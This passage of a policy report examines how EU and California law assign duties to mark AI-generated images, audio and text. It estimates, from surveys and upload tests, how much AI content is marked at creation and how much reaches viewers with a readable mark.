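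- **The systems are not open source.** Kühn argued that the widely used generative AI systems are proprietary, with a thin program on the user's computer that calls a company's servers. This is a fair description of closed APIs, but it does not address image models that people download and run themselves.
- **Permissive licences allow extra terms.** The MIT licence, for example, is irrevocable, but someone who redistributes the software can add conditions. A publisher could therefore add a termination clause. The model would then come with a restriction that the standard licence does not contain, which is what the coalition wanted to avoid.
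- **Copyleft licences already provide for termination.** Copyleft licences, such as the GPL, require people who distribute modified versions to keep them under the same terms. The GPL ends automatically for anyone who breaks it. If a distributor also has a legal obligation that conflicts with the GPL, it must stop distributing the software altogether. Kühn is right that the licence anticipates such conflicts, but a publisher who has to withdraw a model would not find this much of a solution.

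WITNESS (2026), a civil society organisation that helps people record and preserve video evidence, endorsed Kühn's analysis and asked legislators in August to keep compulsory termination. It argued that a developer's compliance achieves nothing once a licensee has removed the marking step, and that termination is then the only way to stop the licensee. It also warned that the public would learn not to rely on marks if only some AI content carried them.

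Under the legislature's compromise, publishers can still terminate a licence, but a publisher whose licence is irrevocable can send a notice instead and leave the licence unchanged. This deals with the coalition's main legal objection. It helps the recipient of the notice less, because they must restore the marks or stop using the model even though the licence still permits its use. California also did not adopt the coalition's preferred solution, which required only a notice in the documentation.

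WITNESS lost compulsory licence termination but gained a route to the Attorney General, who can sue when a small developer could not afford to. The sanction may be weaker, because SB 1000 drops a clause from the 2025 version that let public lawyers ask a court to order a licensee to stop using a system after losing the licence. The general $5,000 penalty remains. TechNet, an industry association, had complained that the June draft made developers police what others did with their models. Under the final procedure, developers still pass on reports but are no longer the only enforcers.

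### How much marking is "technically feasible"?

California's disclosure duty applies only "to the extent it is technically feasible". SB 1000 places this phrase before the whole duty and does not define it. The qualification matters for open models because a developer can include a watermarking step in the software released with an image model, but cannot make that step extraordinarily difficult to remove.

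"To the extent" normally limits a duty to what someone can achieve, so the most natural interpretation is that publishers of open models must provide the best mark they reasonably can, such as a watermark that is on by default. A publisher might argue that the duty disappears for open models because no available mark would meet the standard of permanence. A strict regulator might argue that nobody may publish a generator whose marks are easy to remove. Both positions seem hard to reconcile with the text.

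It is less clear whether the best available mark includes one in the weights. The Commission offers more guidance on the similar phrase in EU law. It considers a method technically feasible if a provider can implement it with current technology, given the system's architecture and operating environment. The test is objective, so a provider cannot use a lack of staff or skill as an excuse, although Article 50(2) separately takes the cost of implementation into account. Providers do not have to adopt methods that are still experimental.

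By that standard, weight-based marks for images are probably not compulsory yet, even for someone who publishes a complete open-source generator in the EU. The image experiment by Xue and colleagues used an older model, and most durability research has concerned text. But the Commission expects providers to update their methods as the state of the art advances. If researchers develop a weight-based mark that survives fine-tuning at little cost, the existing law could require it. California courts have no similar guidance and could take the EU's approach or choose another.

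Model hosts face the same uncertainty because their duty refers to the same disclosures. If a repository contains only a file of image-model weights, and the weights themselves contain no mark, marking depends on the user's software. The host therefore cannot tell from the file whether the images will carry disclosures, and SB 1000 does not specify whether such a file "places disclosures". The EU avoids this problem by excluding bare models, but it therefore requires nothing of the people who publish them.

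The table sets out the duties of each party, with some uncertainty about how courts will apply California's broad definition of a covered provider.

| Party | EU | California |
|---|---|---|
| Publishes weights only | No duty to mark, only encouragement | Probably must provide marks as far as feasible |
| Publishes a ready-to-run generator | Must mark, even under an open-source licence | Must mark images, video and audio as far as feasible |
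| Hosts models for download | No duty under Article 50 | From 2027, may not knowingly offer systems that place no disclosures |
| Runs an open model for customers | Must mark the output of the system it offers | Probably must mark images, video and audio |
| Runs a model privately | No labelling duty | No direct duty unless a licensor sends a notice |
| Runs a large social platform | Encouraged to preserve marks | From 2027, must show standard marks and not knowingly strip them |

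It is unclear whether California's law applies to companies that run open models, because a host may not have "produced" the system it serves. A company that builds its own service around downloaded weights has probably produced a system. If a court disagreed, the company might still count as a licensee and be subject to the notice procedure once it modified the system.

### A hobbyist's model on a stranger's computer

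Suppose a developer releases an open-weight image model along with software that watermarks every picture. A hobbyist trains the model further on photographs of storms and uploads the new weights, without the software, to a model hosting platform. A stranger downloads them, runs them in a program that adds no watermark, generates a picture of a flooded street and posts it on social media.

In the EU, everyone involved may have obeyed the law even though the picture is unmarked. The original developer had to include marking if the release amounted to a complete system, which it probably did. The hobbyist uploaded only a model, which the Commission considers a component that carries no duty under Article 50. The hosting platform has no duty under Article 50 either. The stranger is using AI for personal purposes, so does not have to label the picture, even on a public site.

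The duty to mark output might instead fall on whoever supplied the program the stranger used. If the program came with a model and worked as a complete generator, its publisher could be a provider and should have included marking. If the program only runs models that users get elsewhere, it looks like another component. The stranger can therefore assemble a working generator on their own computer from parts that nobody had to equip with marking.

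Small changes to the story would bring these people back within EU law. If the hobbyist packaged the weights as a ready-made application, the hobbyist could become a provider and have to supply both marks and a way to detect them. But the AI Act defines supplying the market as a commercial activity, so a purely private project might still fall outside the law. If the stranger used the picture on their own monetised news channel, that use would be professional, and they would have to disclose a deepfake. If the stranger opened a website where others could generate flood pictures, they would probably be a provider.

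In California, the hobbyist is probably a covered provider as soon as people in the state can download the model. The Senate analysis describes this kind of person as the reason for removing the threshold. The hobbyist should therefore include a marking step where feasible and direct users to a compatible checking tool. Uploading the weights without the original software would be risky, even if the hobbyist did not intend to mislead anyone.

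If the original developer learns that the hobbyist's version no longer complies, and can identify the hobbyist, it must act. It can terminate the licence, if the licence permits this, or send the notice that starts the 96-hour period. From January 2027, the hosting platform must also remove the model, or have the hobbyist correct it, once it knows that the model places no disclosures. A complaint to the platform could be the quickest remedy, since the platform controls the page and does not need to identify the hobbyist.

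None of this removes the copy on the stranger's computer. The stranger is not a covered provider because they do not offer a generator to the public. The hobbyist or the original developer could in theory send the stranger a notice as a licensee, but only after learning who the stranger was and that their setup had dropped the marks. The social platform, if it is large enough, will have to look for standard provenance data from 2027, but this picture has none. An investigator trying to trace the picture to the hobbyist's model would have to do so without the mark meant to identify its source.

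## How much AI-generated content is marked when it is made?

Most AI-generated images are probably now marked when they are made. The share is lower for text, mainly because ChatGPT marks text by default only in the EU. Both statements are estimates, because companies rarely publish how much their tools produce and people who run a model at home leave no public record of what they make.

The marking rate, M, is an average over three kinds of generation:

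M = c·m₁ + h·m₂ + l·m₃

Here c, h and l are the shares of all items that come from closed services, hosted open models and local copies, and m₁, m₂ and m₃ are the marking rates within those groups. There is reasonable evidence about how often closed and hosted tools mark their output, but poor evidence about the shares.

### Fifty image generators in 2025

Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig (*Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated Content*, 2025) tested 50 widely used image generators before the EU's marking duty applied, so their results reflect what companies did when no EU law required marking.

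The 50 tools came from several places, to cover different business models. Ten were from companies that train their own models and offer free generation in Europe, such as OpenAI, Google, Adobe and Midjourney. Another 30 were the top 15 results for "AI image generation" in Google Search and the top 15 in Apple's App Store, leaving out duplicates of the first ten. Half of these apps named the outside model they used, and half offered a model under their own brand without saying whose it was. The last ten, from Hugging Face, were the five most downloaded image models that visitors could try on the model's own page and five popular demonstration apps.

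The researchers saved at least two pictures from each tool, using one prompt that asked for a PhD student and another that asked for a deepfake photograph of Donald Trump in a McDonald's. If a tool refused the second prompt, they asked instead for a fake photograph of the river Maas flooding Maastricht.

A tool passed if the researchers could detect metadata about AI origin, an invisible watermark or a digital fingerprint in its pictures, or if its documentation said it used such a mark. Nineteen of the 50 tools (38%) passed.

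| Type of tool | Tools with some marking |
|---|---|
| Made by the model's owner | 8 of 10 |
| App that names the outside model it uses | 6 of 15 |
| Model page or demonstration app on Hugging Face | 2 of 10 |
| App that offers an unnamed model under its own brand | 3 of 15 |

Rijsbosch and colleagues describe the watermarking in 19 of the 50 tools (38%) as "adequate", but their test was lenient. Five of the 19 marked only some of their pictures, so only 14 tools, or 28%, did so consistently. The researchers did not test whether the marks would survive editing, and they doubt that most of the techniques were robust enough for the AI Act. Eleven of the 19 relied on metadata with no detectable watermark. None of the 50 combined a C2PA record with a detectable watermark, a combination close to what the EU now asks of signatories to its code of practice.

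Other features of the test could have made the result too low. The researchers had detectors for only two families of invisible watermark, Google's and an open-source one that Stability AI and Black Forest Labs use. They would have missed any watermark that a company kept secret. Some apps had no download button, and saving the picture another way may have removed its metadata.

For open models, the difference in marking between model owners and other companies matters more than the overall figure. None of the five model pages on Hugging Face produced a marked picture, although the developers of several of these models used watermarks elsewhere. Many other apps built on models from Stability AI or Black Forest Labs also produced pictures without the developer's watermark. The developers had published marking software, but the companies running the models often did not use it.

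### Why 38% of tools is not 38% of images

The survey gives every tool the same weight, so an obscure phone app counts as much as ChatGPT. Model owners made up 20% of the sample and marked at a rate of 80%. The other 40 tools marked at a rate of 27.5%, since 11 of them passed. The overall result is therefore:

0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 27.5% = 38%

If model owners instead produced 90% of the images, the same two rates would give about 75%. This is still a simplification, because it treats the tools within each group as equally popular and counts partial marking as full marking. But it shows that the 38% is a poor guide to the share of images that are marked unless we know how much each tool is used.

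The sample also left out local use and services with no free access. Leaving out local use makes the figure too high as an estimate for all AI images, but giving small apps the same weight as the largest services probably lowers it by a larger amount.

### Marking since August 2026

No comparable audit seems to exist yet from after the duties took effect. Indicator, a publication that covers online deception, worked with WITNESS on a census of the detection tools that AI companies offer. They concluded that the tools need work, but testing detectors does not show how many pictures carry a mark. Indicator also describes the number of companies that must comply as large and "a little fuzzy", which would make it hard to draw a representative sample.

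An audit this autumn could not have measured full compliance, because most of the chatbots and image generators people used last summer were already on the market and had until 2 December to comply (Ball, 2026, *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark*). Repeating the 50-tool survey would now be informative, and its researchers have published their software for checking images.

Text would be harder to audit. Scott Aaronson, a former OpenAI researcher who proposed an early text watermark in 2022, welcomed the EU AI Act but was disappointed that the public still had no effective detection tools (quoted in Byrne, 2026, *Despite the EU AI Act’s watermarking rule, AI firms struggle to recognise*). *Watermarks Without Verification* (2026) adds that Article 50 of the Act does not require independent audits, a shared test, or detectors controlled by anyone other than the AI company. For now,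 the best evidence about the largest services is what the companies publish.

| Company | Images | Audio | Video | Text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Signed record and watermark | Watermark | Watermark | Watermark |
| OpenAI | Signed record and watermark | Watermark | No mark listed | Watermark by default in the EU, optional in the API |
| Anthropic | Signed record on supported files | Not generated | Not generated | Watermark worldwide |

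Google's SynthID covers all four types of content, according to United Nations University's *Provenance, Not Proof*. InfoQ reports that Meta adds both C2PA metadata and a watermark to images from its consumer products. Some companies also use visible marks. *AI Watermarking* (2026), an overview of policy and technology, cites Meta's mark on photorealistic images and a small ghost icon on Snapchat's AI pictures. It also notes that Google and Meta have published watermarking methods and code, but outsiders can't tell how closely these match the systems in use.

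Companies allow exceptions to their marking policies, so the share of content they mark can't be inferred from the policies alone. OpenAI says that coverage can vary by product, model, file type, export method and creation date. Pictures made before a company introduced marking also remain in circulation without it. Still, image marking has improved since the 2025 survey, which found only C2PA data in ChatGPT's pictures. These now carry a watermark as well.

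### How much text carries a readable mark?

Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists 19 models with text watermarks, including several from before the law took effect. For six of the older models, the watermark may be unreliable when a customer changes some of the settings that control how randomly the model picks words. Developers often change these settings for ordinary reasons, so some Claude text will lack a reliable mark even though nobody tried to remove it.

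Anthropic does not give a detection rate for its watermark, but it warns that heavy editing, paraphrasing or translation may make the mark unreadable. Anthropic explained in an earlier article that code generally carries less of the watermark than other text because much of it has to be exact. A person's essay also carries less of it when Claude corrects the grammar, because most of the words are still the person's. When Claude translates the essay, every word comes from Claude and the result carries a watermark, so a count of marked text would include some writing whose content came from a person.

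OpenAI has published detection rates for its own method, textGrain. The method detected 80% of 200-token passages in psychology texts, and Rijo reports that the rate rises to about 95% at 400 tokens. Rates are "substantially lower" for mathematics. Changing a quarter of the words reduces detection to 17%. OpenAI says textGrain performed at least as well as the alternatives it tried, including SynthID's text watermark, but has not released the comparison figures.

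At these rates, marking all text would not make all of it detectable. The detector would miss about one in five marked passages from ChatGPT at the EU code's 200-token threshold, even with a favourable subject and no editing.

The regional limit probably matters more, since most ChatGPT users live outside the EU. API customers have little reason to turn the watermark on unless a law requires it, and California's act does not cover text. Google and Anthropic mark a good deal of text, but probably not enough to offset the unmarked text from ChatGPT, APIs and open models.

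### Closed, hosted and local generation

Nobody publishes a reliable breakdown of how many AI images come from closed services, hosted open models and local use. In 2023, Everypixel, a company that sells stock-image software, estimated that people had made more than 15 billion AI images, about 80% of them with tools based on Stable Diffusion, whose weights anyone could download. The 80% includes images made through phone apps and websites as well as on people's own computers, so the share made locally was far lower. Everypixel also had limited data, and the market has changed greatly since then.

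OpenAI reported in April 2025 that ChatGPT users had made more than 700 million images in roughly the first week of its new image tool, or about 100 million a day. Everypixel's total averages about 30 million a day for all tools together over the 16 months or so before its estimate. The OpenAI figure overstates normal use because launch weeks attract unusual interest. Even so, a single closed service was producing enough images to make the 80% figure a bad guide to the present.

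Figures for hosted models are scarcer. Segmind, an inference provider for images and other media, reports in *AI content transparency is now enforceable* that it generates roughly 10 million paid assets a month. ChatGPT's launch-week rate was equivalent to about three billion images a month, or 300 times as many. Hof estimates that there are hundreds of inference providers, so their combined output could still be large, but many serve only text models and most are probably smaller than Segmind. Inference providers may also resell access to closed models, so their totals may overstate open-model use.

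Local use is the least certain of the three. Platforms count downloads, but a single downloaded copy of a model may produce no pictures or a million. Estimates based on company reports leave out local images, so they overstate the share from closed models. Estimates based on downloads could be wrong in either direction.

The table uses made-up shares to show how much this uncertainty matters. In it, closed services mark 90% of their images, which seems reasonable given that eight of ten model owners already marked images in 2025, and local users mark 5%. Hosts mark either 30% of their images, close to the 2025 rate for tools not run by the model's owner, or 90%.

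| Closed / hosted / local shares | Marking rate if hosts mark 30% | Marking rate if hosts mark 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 85% / 10% / 5% | 80% | 86% |
| 60% / 25% / 15% | 62% | 77% |
| 35% / 40% / 25% | 45% | 69% |

The first two rows seem more plausible for images today, given the size of ChatGPT and Gemini, which suggests that between 60% and 85% of new AI images are marked when they are made. This range could easily be wrong because it rests on guesses about the shares. But the marking rate would fall below half only if closed services had a much smaller share than their reported volumes suggest.

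Getting hosts to comply makes the most difference when open models are popular. In the last row, it raises the marking rate by 24 percentage points without any change in what people do at home.

Closed services outside the EU and the United States do not necessarily lower the share of AI-generated content that is marked. CEPA, a transatlantic policy think tank, says China's labelling rules go further than the EU's and include visible marks. Small apps with little presence in any regulated market are more likely to leave content unmarked. Only three of the 40 tools that Rijsbosch and colleagues found outside Hugging Face listed a provider in an EU country.

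There is even less evidence for video. Generating a video takes far more computing power than generating a picture, so a smaller share of videos than of pictures is probably made locally. This should raise the marking rate if the closed services mark their videos. Google does, but OpenAI's list of marked content covers only images and audio.

### Which tools produce harmful content?

A high marking rate for ordinary images is weak evidence that harmful ones are marked, because people who make harmful content often choose tools for their lack of restrictions. Open models appear to be heavily over-represented in AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to remove such material from the internet, reported in 2023 that offenders were downloading open image models and running them offline, where no company could refuse their requests.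 Offenders also trained the models further on images of known victims, which a closed service would not allow.

Similar evidence exists for sexual images of adults made without their consent. In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) found almost 35,000 downloadable model variants that imitate identifiable people. Nearly all the variants targeted women, and users had downloaded them almost 15 million times. The downloads show that demand for such tools extends well beyond a few skilled users, but not how many images people made or how many were sexual.

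Closed tools have also produced this kind of material on a large scale. Around the start of 2026, people used Grok, xAI's chatbot, to undress women in photographs on the social network X. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok made about three million sexualised images in 11 days. Rijsbosch and colleagues had found AI metadata in xAI's images the year before. Marking would have done little for these victims, since many viewers already knew the pictures were fake. Restrictions on what Grok would generate could have prevented much of the harm.

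Mainstream services appear in other well-known cases too. In January 2024, the news site 404 Media traced sexual deepfakes of the singer Taylor Swift to a group whose members used Microsoft's Designer. That same month, New Hampshire voters received calls that imitated President Biden's voice and told them not to vote in the state's primary. The person who made the recording said they had used ElevenLabs, a closed voice service. A watermark could have helped investigators identify the recording, but most people who answered the phone could not have checked for one.

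People who make political fakes often don't need a local model. In the 2025 survey, only a few of the 50 tools refused to make a deepfake of Trump, and users could still ask those tools for a fake flood instead. It is hard to tell which tools fraudsters use most, because public accounts usually describe the trick and the amount stolen but not the software that produced the fake voice or face.

Closed tools are probably over-represented among the political and celebrity fakes whose tool is known. Closed services keep accounts and logs, and some add marks, all of which help investigators trace a fake to them. Fakes from local models are harder to trace unless their makers discuss their methods, as offenders on abuse forums do. The share of harmful content that carries a mark may therefore be lower than the known cases suggest.

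## How many marks survive until someone sees the content?

A mark on an AI-generated picture helps viewers only if software can still read it when the picture reaches them. In September 2026, researchers uploaded marked AI files to four large social platforms, which labelled about two thirds of them, a much larger share than in tests a year earlier. Signed photographs are still very rare, even on news sites.

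### Members, products and pictures

In February 2026, C2PA (2026) announced that more than 6,000 members and affiliates had live applications of Content Credentials. Far fewer products have passed its conformance programme, which assesses whether a product follows the standard and meets minimum security requirements. According to C2PA, 54 products from 31 companies passed between the programme's launch in June 2025 and mid-May 2026, and more than 120 other companies had expressed interest. Companies can use the standard without joining the programme, so the figure of 54 undercounts working tools. The figure of 6,000 is a poor measure of everyday use, because a member with a live application may sign millions of files or only a few dozen.

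IPTC measures how often signed pictures appear on news sites. Once a month, its monitor visits a curated list of major publishers worldwide, takes up to 20 recent articles from each, and checks each article's lead image for embedded metadata. The aim, according to IPTC's *About Metawatch* (2026), is to find out how much information survives between the photographer's camera and the article page. The monitor skips smaller pictures because many are adverts or placeholders, and IPTC accepts that publishers may strip their metadata to save bandwidth. Lead images are the most likely to come from a news agency with their credits intact, so the sample should overstate how often publishers keep metadata.

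IPTC's *C2PA content credentials* (2026) reports July 2026 results in which 15 of 6,845 images (0.22%) had Content Credentials. OpenAI had signed six of these, IPTC four, Adobe three and the design company Canva two. None had a camera maker's signature. Four of the 15 came from IPTC's own website and the rest from other publishers.

By 1 November, the share had risen to 0.54% of 7,350 images from 477 sites, or about 40 images (IPTC, *Metawatch*, 2026). Four were again on IPTC's own site, and all four failed validation (IPTC, 2026). IPTC sets the industry's metadata standards, so if it has trouble publishing valid records, smaller newsrooms will probably find it harder.

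The monitor cannot distinguish a picture that lost its record from one that never had one. Older kinds of metadata suggest that loss is common. Wire services have long expected photographs to carry a creator, caption, credit and copyright notice, yet 89.3% of the images in IPTC's September run had no embedded metadata. Publishers can fix this, as USA Today did. It had no image credits in a 2019 study but had them on 95% of its lead images in 2026. However, the Washington Post fell from 31% to zero over the same period, and across four of IPTC's 2026 runs, twice as many publishers lost their metadata as gained it.

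These figures mainly concern authenticity credentials. Most lead images on news sites are presumably photographs, which never had an AI disclosure, so the 0.22% does not measure how often marks on AI-generated content survive.

### Cameras and phones

Few signed photographs reach news sites partly because few cameras sign them. The first consumer camera with Content Credentials was Leica's M11-P in October 2023, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). Sony and Fujifilm followed in 2024. The photography site PetaPixel asked every camera manufacturer why progress was so slow, and reported in mid-2025 in *Thanks to a Disjointed Rollout, C2PA Content Credentials Look Stuck* that camera makers were waiting for news publishers to adopt the system, while publishers were waiting for more cameras to support it.

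Phones could make a bigger difference because people take far more pictures with them. Samsung's Galaxy S25 initially added a record only to photographs edited with AI, so unedited photographs carried no record of their origin. PetaPixel called this backward because it is easier to prove that a photograph is real than that one is fake. *Digital Provenance*, an overview of the technology by the consultancy Rubinlake, lists both the S25 and Google's Pixel 10 as phones that sign pictures when they are taken, so Samsung may have changed its approach.

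Broadcasters can sign their own output without waiting for cameras that sign footage. IPTC reports that France Télévisions has signed its midday and evening news bulletins every day since September 2025, and that viewers can see the signed files on a special page of its website. Someone who sees a clip of a bulletin on social media would still depend on the platform to keep the provenance record.

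### Why uploads lose their records

Platforms re-compress uploads, which often discards the manifest. Even a copied manifest would fail validation, because its hash would no longer match the new file. One of the 15 images in IPTC's July results had this problem: its signature was genuine, but the file had changed after signing. This typically happens when a content delivery network, which stores copies of a site's files close to its readers, re-encodes a picture.

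To deliver a valid record, the platform has to write a new manifest for each new file, link it to the original manifest and sign it. The C2PA standard allows such chains, so the main obstacle is the cost of building this process and running it on every upload.

Records can also disappear before the upload. A journalist at The Decoder found that the download button in OpenAI's video app, Sora, kept the Content Credentials, but right-clicking the same video and choosing "Save as" removed them from the saved copy. A user could easily lose the record this way without knowing it existed.

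### Finding a lost record again

A watermark that carries the identifier of a stored manifest can reconnect a copy to that manifest. A fingerprint can do the same without hiding anything in the picture. A checker computes the fingerprint from the copy and searches a database for a close match.

Fingerprint matching is probabilistic. Suppose each fingerprint has 64 bits, and a re-compressed copy usually differs from its original in a few of them. If fingerprints behaved like random strings, two unrelated pictures would differ in about 32 bits. A checker that accepts up to 10 differences would then match a random pair about once in 100 million comparisons, so a search through a billion stored pictures would return about ten false matches. Accepting only five differences would almost eliminate these errors but would miss copies that people have cropped or edited more heavily.

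Both methods work only if the company behind the generator stored a record. They cannot help with a picture from a local model if the user never made a record of it.

*Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) argues that watermarks and signed records work better together when the watermark links to the fuller signed record than when both repeat the same claim. That makes sense for an investigator who needs a file's history. A platform that only wants to label AI content doesn't need the fuller record, because a watermark that identifies the generator is enough.

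### What platforms labelled in upload tests

In one of the first tests, *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025), Washington Post reporters generated a Sora video, confirmed that it had Content Credentials, and posted it on eight platforms with the default settings. All eight removed the credentials. Only YouTube disclosed that the video was "Altered or synthetic content", and viewers had to open the description to see this. The results suggest that platforms routinely stripped credentials, though one video is too few to estimate a labelling rate.

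Indicator tested more content in autumn 2025, publishing 516 posts with AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms labelled 169 of them, or 33%. Pinterest labelled the largest share, at 55%. Google and Meta regularly failed to label content from their own AI tools.

Indicator repeated the test in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* reports improvement on every platform except Instagram. Whether a post received a label depended on the platform, the generator and the device used for the upload.

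The most recent test, *Drowning in AI Slop* (Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues, 2026), covers more generators. On 21 September 2026, the researchers used ten popular AI tools to make 17 realistic images and videos of a person walking down a street. They posted them on Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube from accounts with no other content, and checked for automatic labels after 24 hours. The platforms had labelled 36 of the 59 uploads (61%).

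| Platform | Indicator, March 2026 | Rijsbosch and colleagues, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 15 of 105 images (14%) | 14 of 17 (82%) |
| LinkedIn | 67% | Not tested |
| Pinterest | 67% | Not tested |
| TikTok | About a third | 10 of 17 (59%) |
| X | Not tested | 7 of 17 (41%) |
| YouTube | About half | 5 of 8 (63%) |

The 61% slightly understates how well platforms handled marked content, because both files from one tool, Luma, had a visible watermark but no machine-readable signal. Without Luma's seven uploads, the platforms labelled 34 of 52, or 65%.

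Instagram's improvement looks too large to be chance, although the two tests used different generators. The figures for individual platforms are still rough. For example, one more label would change YouTube's result by more than 12 percentage points. Instagram and YouTube also put some labels only in the post's description, where many viewers will never see them.

### Marks that platforms fail to read

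Platforms miss some marks because AI companies write them in different formats. IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress* (2026) used Indicator's March results to infer which formats each platform read. Meta's AI tool wrote an ordinary metadata field that records how a picture was made, while OpenAI and Google put the same information inside a C2PA manifest. Instagram seemed to read only the ordinary field, and LinkedIn only the manifest. Pinterest looked for both but recognised OpenAI's manifests and not Google's, which used a different version of the standard.

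IPTC recommends that every generator write both formats. This would take little effort and could help immediately, because platforms would not have to change anything.

Labelling was still uneven in September. The platforms labelled all seven uploads from Google's Gemini. Instagram and X labelled OpenAI's image and video, but TikTok, which says it reads C2PA metadata, labelled neither. YouTube also failed to label OpenAI's video, although it had recognised all of OpenAI's content in March. Rubinlake cites another test, from June 2026, in which only three of nine major platforms accepted signed files automatically.

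Watermarks survived posting better than metadata did. Rijsbosch and colleagues downloaded what they had posted and found that most of the original provenance signals were gone, but Google's and OpenAI's verification tools could still detect their own watermarks. A suspicious viewer with the right tool could check some pictures that the platform had stripped of metadata and left unlabeled. Most viewers won't do this, so a label in the feed reaches far more people.

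TikTok was the only platform that consistently wrote its own AI label into the files people downloaded from it, including as a C2PA record. This is useful because people often save a video from one platform and post it on another.

### AI content that other people posted

Test uploads show how platforms treat files straight from a generator. Ordinary posts may have gone through several apps first, and some never had a mark. Rijsbosch and colleagues therefore also collected 10,722 public posts and had experts examine 500 of them. Most of the search terms, such as "flood", "war" and "trump", concerned risky subjects.

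Among the posts they found with these words, the experts identified 43 deepfakes, of which 14 (33%) had the platform's AI label. The rest could have come from generators that do not mark their output, lost their marks along the way, or carried marks that the platform failed to read. The study cannot separate these causes. The deepfakes in the sample, including those found with AI-related search words, had a median of 160,000 views where view counts were available.

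The true labelling rate for deepfakes could be even lower. The experts counted a post as AI-generated only when they saw clear signs, so they probably missed the most convincing fakes. Creators applied roughly 40% of the labels on Instagram and TikTok in the full collection, so some of the 14 labels may not have come from a surviving mark.

Labelling was more common among posts found using words such as "aigenerated". People who use these words are already open about using AI, so they may be less likely to remove a mark or more likely to add a label themselves. This pattern fits the idea that marks work best for users who do not want to deceive anyone.

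### Warnings about overpromising

*Overpromising on Digital Provenance and Security*, a commentary from the research institute RAND, warns against exaggerating the security benefits of provenance technology, according to Rubinlake's summary. Rubinlake concludes that organisations should write down what a provenance record does and does not prove before they show the record to the public.

In *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026) analysed C2PA's core protocols with formal methods, which use mathematical models to check whether a protocol has the properties its designers claim. They concluded that the current specifications fall short of their stated security goals, and that relying on them too early could mislead users, platforms and policymakers.

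Such weaknesses can also arise in products. Nikon added C2PA signing to its Z6 III camera in August 2025 and then discovered a vulnerability in it. Fstoppers' *What Is Truth in a Post-Photography World?* reports that Nikon revoked the compromised certificates and suspended the service, which had not returned by early 2026. The revocation limited the damage, but photographers who had done nothing wrong also lost the ability to sign.

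These criticisms matter most for authenticity credentials. They matter less for AI disclosures on pictures from careless users, who have no reason to forge anything. The upload tests suggest that marks on those pictures fail mainly because platforms strip or ignore them.

### Calculating end-to-end coverage

End-to-end coverage, E, is the share of AI-generated items that reach viewers with a readable mark. For each group of generators i, it multiplies the group's share of all items, wᵢ, by its marking rate, mᵢ, and the survival rate of its marks, sᵢ. The results are then added together:

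E = Σ wᵢ · mᵢ · sᵢ

The survival rate differs by group because companies use different marks. A service that adds only metadata will lose more of its marks than one that also uses a watermark.

Take an invented example in which closed services make 70% of items and mark 95% of them. Other generators make the remaining 30% and mark 10%. Half of all marks survive, whichever generator made them. Coverage is then:

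E = (0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.10) × 0.5 = (0.665 + 0.03) × 0.5 ≈ 35%

Regulators could try to raise this figure by making the other generators mark as reliably as closed services, or by making more marks survive.

| Change | End-to-end coverage |
|---|---|
| No change | 35% |
| Other generators also mark 95% | 48% |
| 90% of marks survive | 63% |
| Both | 86% |

Improving mark survival adds 28 percentage points, more than twice the 13 points from binding every remaining generator. Raising survival from 50% to about 68% would be enough to match that 13-point gain. Better survival has the larger effect because it applies to every marked item, while binding the remaining generators affects only 30% of items.

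Preserving marks on platforms is also more practical than getting more generators to add them. A few large platforms handle much of what people see, and California will require them to show standard marks from 2027. Many of the generators that don't yet mark their output run on private computers, where regulators cannot enforce marking.

The advantage of preserving marks shrinks as more of them survive. Once 90% survive, saving the last 10% would add only 7 points, while binding the other generators would add 23. Regulators who had already gotten platforms to preserve marks would then have more reason to pursue inference providers that do not mark content.

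A rough estimate of coverage for real-world images is the 65% labelling rate from September multiplied by the share of new images that tools mark, estimated earlier at 60% to 85%. The result is about 39% to 55% on the four platforms, if a visible label counts as survival. This could be too low, because the test weighted generators similarly and the platforms labelled 11 of the 14 uploads from Gemini and OpenAI, which are among the most widely used. It could be too high, because the researchers uploaded untouched files, while ordinary users post screenshots and edited copies.

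Coverage may be much lower for harmful content than for content overall. Suppose closed services make only 20% of the pictures of some harmful kind and mark 95% of those they make, while other generators mark none. If half the marks survive, coverage is 9.5%, and if all of them survive, it is still only 19%. People who want to deceive also remove marks deliberately, so marks on their pictures probably survive less often than marks on ordinary users' pictures.

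## What does a missing mark tell anyone?

As more AI-generated pictures carry a readable disclosure, a picture without one becomes less likely to be AI-generated. Viewers then have reason to trust it a little more, and they will extend the same trust to a fake whose maker avoided the disclosure. A missing authenticity credential is currently almost no evidence either way, because hardly any photographs have one. A platform that distrusted every picture without one would therefore mostly be distrusting real photographs.

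### A feed of 1,000 pictures

Suppose a social media feed contains 1,000 pictures, 300 AI-made and 700 photographs, and no photograph carries an AI disclosure by mistake. If end-to-end coverage is 50%, viewers see a disclosure on 150 of the AI pictures. The other 850 pictures have none, and 150 of those (18%) are AI-made. If coverage rises to 90%, 730 pictures have no disclosure and only 30 of them (4%) are AI-made.

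In general, if a is the share of pictures that are AI-made and E is coverage, then

P(AI | no disclosure) = a(1 − E) / (1 − aE)

The odds that a picture in this feed is AI-made start at 300 to 700. A missing disclosure multiplies them by 1 − E, so coverage of 50% halves the odds and coverage of 90% cuts them to a tenth. The result also depends on how common AI pictures were initially, as the table shows.

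| AI share of the feed | Chance that a picture without a disclosure is AI-made, at no coverage | At 50% coverage | At 90% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 3% | 0.5% |
| 30% | 30% | 18% | 4% |
| 60% | 60% | 43% | 13% |

The earlier estimate of coverage for images on four large platforms was roughly 39% to 55%. If 30% of the pictures in a feed are AI-made, a picture without a disclosure then has a 16% to 21% chance of having come from a generator. That is too high for a viewer to assume the picture is real and too low to justify calling it a fake. According to Hof, a mark is useful to anyone who finds it even if many providers don't take part, but a missing mark supports a conclusion only if most of them do.

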